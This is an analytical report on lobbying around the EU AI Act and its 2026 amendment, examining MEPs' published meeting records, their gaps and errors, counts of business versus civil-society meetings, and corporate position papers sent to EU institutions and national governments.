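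The register's exemption for governments also applied under the 2019 rule, so neither co-rapporteur had to declare a scheduled meeting with US officials about the Act.

### The 2023 extension to all MEPs and assistants

The Parliament tightened the rule after Qatargate, a corruption scandal that broke in December 2022 over alleged payments from Qatar and other states to influence its work. Since 1 November 2023, all MEPs and their assistants have had to publish scheduled meetings with lobbyists and representatives of non-EU governments. By then, the Parliament had already adopted its position on the AI Act, in June, and only the last weeks of the trilogues remained.

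The first full-year figures come from the Parliament elected in June 2024. In *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in*, an analysis for Transparency International EU, Porche (2025) counted over 30,000 published meetings, about four times as many as in a similar period of the previous term (a 314% increase). Porche attributes most of the increase to the new rule.

If that is right, the data for 2021 to 2023 are missing a large share of the Parliament's contacts with lobbyists. The gap may be smaller for the AI Act's negotiators, who already had to publish their meetings. Most of the missing contacts would be those of their assistants and of the hundreds of other MEPs who could table amendments to the Act and vote on it.

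Some MEPs still publish nothing. Porche found 88 without any entries after a year and thought it more likely that they had failed to declare their meetings than that they had held none. Every member of the Greens/EFA group had published, but nearly 40% of those in the far-right Europe of Sovereign Nations group or in no group had not. The numbers may have improved since. EUmatrix counts 662 MEPs with declared policy meetings between June 2024 and February 2026. In a Parliament of 720 seats, that would leave about 58 with none, though the comparison is inexact because some members arrived or left during the term.

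The quality of the entries is also a problem. For about half of the meetings, MEPs typed in the organisation's name as free text instead of selecting it from the Transparency Register. "Exchange of views" was among the most common meeting subjects.

The reform also left older gaps in place, since MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists and unscheduled meetings remain exempt from disclosure. Porche recommends extending the duty to all Parliament staff, which suggests that it does not yet cover the political groups' advisers, who help draft amendments. Sanctions include reprimands, and Porche considers the system "not fit for purpose".

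### Benifei's entries since 2024

Benifei's more recent entries give a close view of what an MEP's record contains. Tudorache left the Parliament in 2024, so he has no equivalent record for the current term. MP of the Week's *Brando Benifei* (2026), a page on a website that copies the Parliament's official data, lists 199 meetings that Benifei declared between 3 September 2024 and 28 May 2026. One of them was with OpenAI:

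| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 8 October 2025 |
| Capacity | Member |
| Subject | AI Act Code of Practice |
| Procedure | None given |
| Organisation | OpenAI OpCo, LLC |
| Register | Registered |

The Code of Practice sets out how makers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. The entry does not record what OpenAI wanted from Benifei, who represented the company or how long they talked. The 2019 rule would not have required him to publish the entry, because he met the company as an ordinary member and the Parliament had finished its work on the Act.

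Two other entries show how a leading role changes what is recorded. On 4 February 2025, Benifei met the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, about "Implementation of the AI Act". He declared that meeting as an ordinary member. The next day he met the institute again as shadow rapporteur on the AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal about compensation for harm. The second entry includes the procedure number, so a search for that proposal will find it. He declared only 8 of the 199 meetings as a shadow rapporteur.

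His subject lines are often short and inconsistent. Some refer to specific laws, but others read "AI", "Artificial Intelligence" or "Meeting on the UE digital and AI policies". Several use "IA", the Italian abbreviation, which a search for "AI" would miss.

The names of organisations vary too. A technology trade association appears in November 2024 as "ITI - The Information Technology Industry Council", with a link to its register entry. In March 2025 it appears as "Information Technology Industry Council", and MP of the Week marks it as not in the register. The site matches the other party to a register entry in 70% of Benifei's meetings. The remaining 30% cannot all have been with unregistered lobbyists, since they include meetings with organisations whose names were mismatched, like this one, and with foreign embassies, which do not have to register.

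Labels can also be missing where they would matter most. On 28 January 2026, Benifei became a shadow rapporteur on the AI omnibus, the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act. Only two of his entries have that proposal's procedure number. They record meetings with the engineering company Siemens in December 2025 and with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, in January 2026. Both meetings took place before his appointment.

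No entry between his appointment and the end of May has the procedure number. On 10 February he met the European Trade Union Confederation about the "AI Act", but the entry gives his capacity as "Member" and names no procedure. A search by procedure number cannot show whether he held no scheduled meetings on the omnibus in those four months or declared them without the number.

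## What the published meetings show about AI Act lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory searched MEPs' meeting entries for mentions of AI twice during the negotiations, in January and October 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of MEPs' declared meetings on AI in the first count and 67% in the second. The group also counted senior Commission officials' meetings on AI, and there the figure was 87%. These percentages cover meetings about AI in general and leave out the national governments in the Council, whose diplomats had no duty to publish their meetings.

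### The two counts of MEP meetings

Parltrack supplied the data for both counts by scraping (automatically copying) the entries on the Parliament's website. The researchers selected entries whose "title" or "related" field mentioned artificial intelligence in any language. They used public information to sort the lobbyists into companies, trade associations, civil society groups, academic or research bodies, and public bodies.

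| | First MEP count | Second MEP count | Commission count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to 16 January 2023 | January to 12 October 2023 | 2023 |
| Meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| With companies and trade associations | 565 (56%) | 185 (67%) | 84 (87%) |
| With civil society | 13% | About 10% | 12 (12%) |
| With academia | 13% | Not given | 1 (1%) |

The first count covered 551 lobbyists, who averaged fewer than two meetings each. Google had the most meetings with 28, followed by the European consumer organisation BEUC with 18, Microsoft with 14 and Siemens with 12. Two digital rights groups, European Digital Rights and AlgorithmWatch, were also in the top ten. Civil society representatives told Schyns they found the Parliament more receptive than the Council.

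"Business" here includes much more than the large American technology companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta together had 52 meetings, or 13% of the 391 that MEPs held with individual companies. They also had indirect access through some of the 174 meetings with trade associations. For example, DOT Europe, which has large technology companies on its board, had nine meetings.

In the second count, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 225 of the 277 meetings took place before the Parliament voted on its position in June 2023. There were 67 in March, nearly a quarter of the total. The American Chamber of Commerce had seven meetings that month, while Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had four each.

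Only 52 published meetings took place between the June vote and 12 October. The summer recess explains part of the drop, and late publication may explain more of it.

### How far the percentages hold

The figure of 565 business meetings overstates the number held on the AI Act. The first count starts in 2019, but the Commission proposed the Act only in April 2021. The second count starts well after the proposal, but its keywords would also match meetings about AI in medicine or the AI Liability Directive. Both searches would also miss meetings on the Act with vaguer subject lines.

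The first count also included meetings whose records mentioned AIDA, the Parliament's special committee on AI, which studied AI broadly but did not negotiate the Act. The method note for the second count does not mention AIDA. If the committee's work attracted more academics and public bodies than the Act did, part of the rise from 56% to 67% comes from a change in method.

The business share also depends on which meetings are counted. The 1,012 meetings include 154 with governments and public agencies, most of which the EU does not count as interest representatives, and 36 with lobbyists whom the researchers did not classify. Without these, the business share of the first count rises from 56% to 69%.

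Late entries are another source of error, and the two datasets give a rough idea of its size. In January 2023, Parltrack found 35,287 meetings of all kinds. In October, it found 38,922 from before 2023. MEPs therefore seem to have added more than 3,600 old meetings in those nine months, about 9% of the later total, although changes in the scraping could explain some of the difference.

If AI meetings were published late at the same rate, the first count missed about 100 of them. The business share would be 60% if all of those were with companies and trade associations, and 51% if none were. So late entries alone would not have changed the finding that business had most of the meetings. This calculation cannot account for meetings that MEPs never published.

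Those missing meetings probably make the business share look too low. MEPs from the centre-right EPP and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61% of the industry meetings in the first count but only 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left accounted for nearly half of the civil society meetings and 13% of the industry ones. Most MEPs were publishing voluntarily, and the nationalist Identity and Democracy group had declared no meetings on AI. If right-leaning MEPs published less often than left-leaning ones, the data undercount industry meetings more than civil society ones. The direction of this bias is an inference, since nobody knows whom the MEPs who published nothing met.

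### Senior Commission officials

The Commission's 87% is not directly comparable with the Parliament's 67%, because the Parliament's total may include meetings with public authorities. The Commission's rules exempted such meetings, and its 97 meetings include none. The 69% from the first count, which leaves public bodies out, is a fairer comparison, though it covers an earlier period. On that basis, business still had a larger share of the meetings at the Commission, but the gap is 18 percentage points rather than 20.

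Google had ten meetings on AI with Commissioners and their cabinets in 2023, almost as many as all civil society groups had with senior officials. Meetings peaked in June and July, just after the Parliament adopted its position. This timing is consistent with Corporate Europe Observatory's inference that lobbyists saw the Commission as a way to influence the trilogues, where its official role was to mediate.

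### Did the meetings change the text?

The argument that lobbying influenced the Act rests mainly on events in spring 2023. In March, Benifei and Tudorache proposed classing AI systems as high-risk if they could produce complex texts without human oversight, which would have covered ChatGPT. Lobbying peaked that month. The Parliament then dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk and chose lighter, tiered duties. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies' efforts "appear to have been successful".

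But the proposal would have led companies to ask for meetings whether or not those meetings achieved anything. Inside the Parliament, Voss, the EPP's shadow rapporteur, objected that it would make many harmless activities high-risk, and his group and Renew had already tabled amendments for lighter duties in 2022. The meeting data don't show whether companies had persuaded those MEPs earlier or had found people who already agreed with them.

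Some changes to the text went against the companies. In February 2023, Schyns thought it "highly unlikely" that the trilogues would produce strict duties for general-purpose AI. Four months later, the Parliament voted to require developers of foundation models, the large models on which other applications are built, to identify foreseeable risks. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the copyright requirement. The final Act contains duties for general-purpose models, although Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that the last round of talks severely weakened most of them.

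A Microsoft paper from October 2023 is sometimes better evidence of access than the meeting counts, but it too has a weakness. On 13 October, the company sent governments an "updated position" asking them to regulate only the most capable foundation models. The first press reports that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models appeared four days later. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof that Microsoft had inside knowledge. But Google had made much the same request in early September, so Microsoft could have reached its position without a leak.

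The high-risk rules match what companies asked for more closely. Companies had long wanted to judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. During the trilogues, the Commission proposed a "filter" that would let them do so under certain conditions. Negotiators agreed to it in principle in late October, even though the Parliament's own legal service had warned that it gave producers wide discretion. The companies got much of what they wanted, but the Parliament had already proposed its own opt-out, under which companies would notify the authorities.

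Google and Meta did not respond when Schyns asked for comment on these findings, and Microsoft said it was "unable to accommodate" her request. Allied for Startups, an association whose sponsors include several large technology companies, said it developed its positions with its start-up members, many of whom the proposed duties would also affect.

### What access-to-documents requests added

Most of what outsiders know about the companies' arguments comes from documents that institutions released on request. The Commission's minutes show that Microsoft and Roberto Viola of DG CONNECT met in July 2021 and discussed how the Act might affect start-ups and small businesses. At a March 2023 meeting, Microsoft asked the Commission to focus regulation on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". That would have put the duties on the businesses using a model and largely spared its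 developer.

Google made a similar case in a paper it sent to the Commission in July 2022. The company argued that general-purpose systems were not high-risk in themselves, and that their developers would find some of the Act's requirements "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". The paper became public only through a request for documents.

Documents obtained through requests also showed objections from companies outside the AI industry. Uber opposed treating all AI used in employment as high-risk, and Snap opposed the same label for biometric categorisation, which sorts people by physical traits such as their faces.

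Such requests do not cover MEPs, so the public record of what was said in meetings is much fuller for the Commission, even though MEPs declared many more meetings on AI.

### The gap in the Council

National diplomats in the Council did not have to declare meetings with lobbyists. An EU official told Schyns that such contacts fell within "the hard core" of each member state's sovereignty. Many member states had no register that would let outsiders trace their meetings with companies.

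Lobbyists were in contact with governments. In October 2021, Facebook told the cabinet of Thierry Breton, the Commissioner for the internal market, that it was in touch with member states and MEPs about the Act. The public knows this only because the Commission kept minutes. In autumn 2022, Microsoft sent an open letter to the Czech government, which held the Council presidency, arguing that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. The US government sent the Czechs a paper raising similar concerns.

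The most detailed evidence comes from Sweden, whose government released documents to Corporate Europe Observatory. During the trilogues, Google and Microsoft sent position papers to member states. Microsoft asked them to delete references to independent experts, who would have checked the models, and to exempt models that a company had not put on the market.

Meta sent a 134-page document laid out like the one the negotiators were using. Three columns gave the positions of the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. The fourth column, which the official version used for the agreed text, contained Meta's suggested wording and its reasons. A diplomat could have copied an amendment from it. The document shows how precise the lobbying was, but not whether any government used the wording.

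Lobbying by European companies could be even harder to trace, because a meeting between a company and its own government would not appear in any EU dataset. France, Germany and Italy pushed against binding rules for foundation models in November 2023. France had hopes for Mistral AI, a start-up that Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had advised from its founding. O publicly criticised the proposed rules and helped start an open letter against them that 150 European companies signed. Because the published meetings leave out any lobbying of national governments, they may exaggerate the role of American companies, which had to do more of their lobbying in Brussels.

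### Technology companies' meetings since 2025

The Commission and Parliament have since widened the duty to publish meetings, so more recent figures come from a fuller record. Large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025, according to a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl cited in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025). Amazon had 43 of the Commission meetings and Apple 29, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*.

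The 378 meetings average about three per working day. The total includes meetings on any subject, although AI was the most common, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). It is not comparable with the 277 meetings of 2023, which were with all kinds of lobbyists but only about AI.

Changes in the rules can also make a change in behaviour look larger than it was. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, counts 38 meetings between Meta and far-right MEPs in the current term, compared with one in the whole previous term. The earlier figure is probably too low, because ordinary MEPs could leave their meetings unpublished for most of that term. Meta may well have changed its strategy too.

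The latest large count is a Financial Times analysis from October 2026, reported by Andersen (2026) in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*. It found that since June 2024 Google had held 302 meetings with the Commission and the Parliament, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any single European company. The environmental group WWF had even more, 431, but frequent meetings evidently do not guarantee results, since environmental groups struggled to stop several changes to EU climate policy.

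The newspaper treated its figures as estimates because it found errors and gaps in the data, which it partly corrected by hand. Its count of about 29,000 MEP meetings with unregistered organisations needs particular caution because of the mismatched names in MEPs' entries.

Business also has most of the meetings on other subjects. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) cites figures from the news service Table.Media showing that companies had 40% of meetings with Commissioners' cabinets in 2025, business associations 29% and NGOs 16%. The combined business share of 69% is well below the 87% for AI in 2023, which suggests that business dominated AI lobbying to an unusual degree, although the two counts cover different years and groups of officials.

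The digital industry's declared annual lobbying budget has also risen, from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). These figures cover lobbying on every subject, not just the AI Act.

### Meetings on the AI omnibus

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changes to the AI Act and to several other digital laws. People often call the whole package the "Digital Omnibus", but it contains two proposals that went through the Parliament separately.

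| | AI omnibus | Wider Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure number | 2025/0359(COD) | 2025/0360(COD) |
| Main subject | The AI Act | Data protection, privacy, cybersecurity and data sharing |
| Status | In force since 27 July 2026 | Council position agreed in October 2026 |
| McNamara's role | Rapporteur | Shadow rapporteur |
| Meetings he declared in that role | 19 | 6 |

The Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI omnibus were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew. The law moved quickly because its supporters wanted to postpone duties for high-risk systems before those duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the Council adopted its mandate on 13 March, the Parliament adopted its position on 26 March, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The Parliament approved the deal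 on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law is now Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

MP of the Week's *Michael McNamara* (2026) lists the 19 meetings that McNamara, one of the two lead negotiators, held as rapporteur between 3 February and 16 April. At least 11 were with companies or business associations, including OpenAI, IBM, Adobe, Mastercard and DOT Europe. He also met the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a doctors' association and Ireland's media regulator. Only two of the 19 meetings took place between the Parliament's vote and the deal in May.

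All 19 entries have the procedure number, but mistakes remain. A twentieth entry, which has no procedure number, gives the subject "AI Omnibus" for a meeting with Fair Seas, an Irish marine conservation coalition, so the subject is probably wrong. OpenAI is listed as "Open ai" and therefore appears as unregistered, although the same page shows it as registered in December 2024.

Other counts mix the two proposals or concern only the wider one. The Financial Times found 22 Google meetings on the "digital omnibus", which Andersen describes as a package that would give companies more freedom to train AI on personal data. That change was part of the wider proposal, so the 22 meetings are not a count for the AI omnibus. The wider proposal also has a different rapporteur, Aura Salla, a former Meta lobbyist. In its *Call to withdraw European Parliament's Digital Omnibus rapporteur appointment*,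 Transparency International EU objected that she had not declared that job as a potential conflict of interest.

For the AI omnibus, companies' written demands are better evidence than meeting totals. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared these demands with the Commission's proposal. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, had asked for the high-risk rules to be delayed until at least 12 months after the relevant technical standards appeared, and the Commission proposed a delay. DigitalEurope also wanted to abolish mandatory registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed dropping registration for systems that companies had themselves judged not to be high-risk.

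These matches show that the Commission's proposal suited the industry, but not that lobbying caused it, because officials could have had their own reasons, such as the late arrival of the standards. But the Commission heard mostly from companies while it prepared the package. LobbyControl counts 114 companies and nine civil society organisations among the 138 participants in five preparatory workshops.

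National governments' contacts with lobbyists remain the hardest to see. In March 2026, Martin Ruby, Meta's chief lobbyist for the Nordic countries, emailed a Danish official. He had heard that the Council, under its Cypriot presidency, was reversing some of the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals, and he asked for time to discuss it. Duffy (2026) published the email in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* in October, a week after the Council agreed a position that restored many of those proposals.
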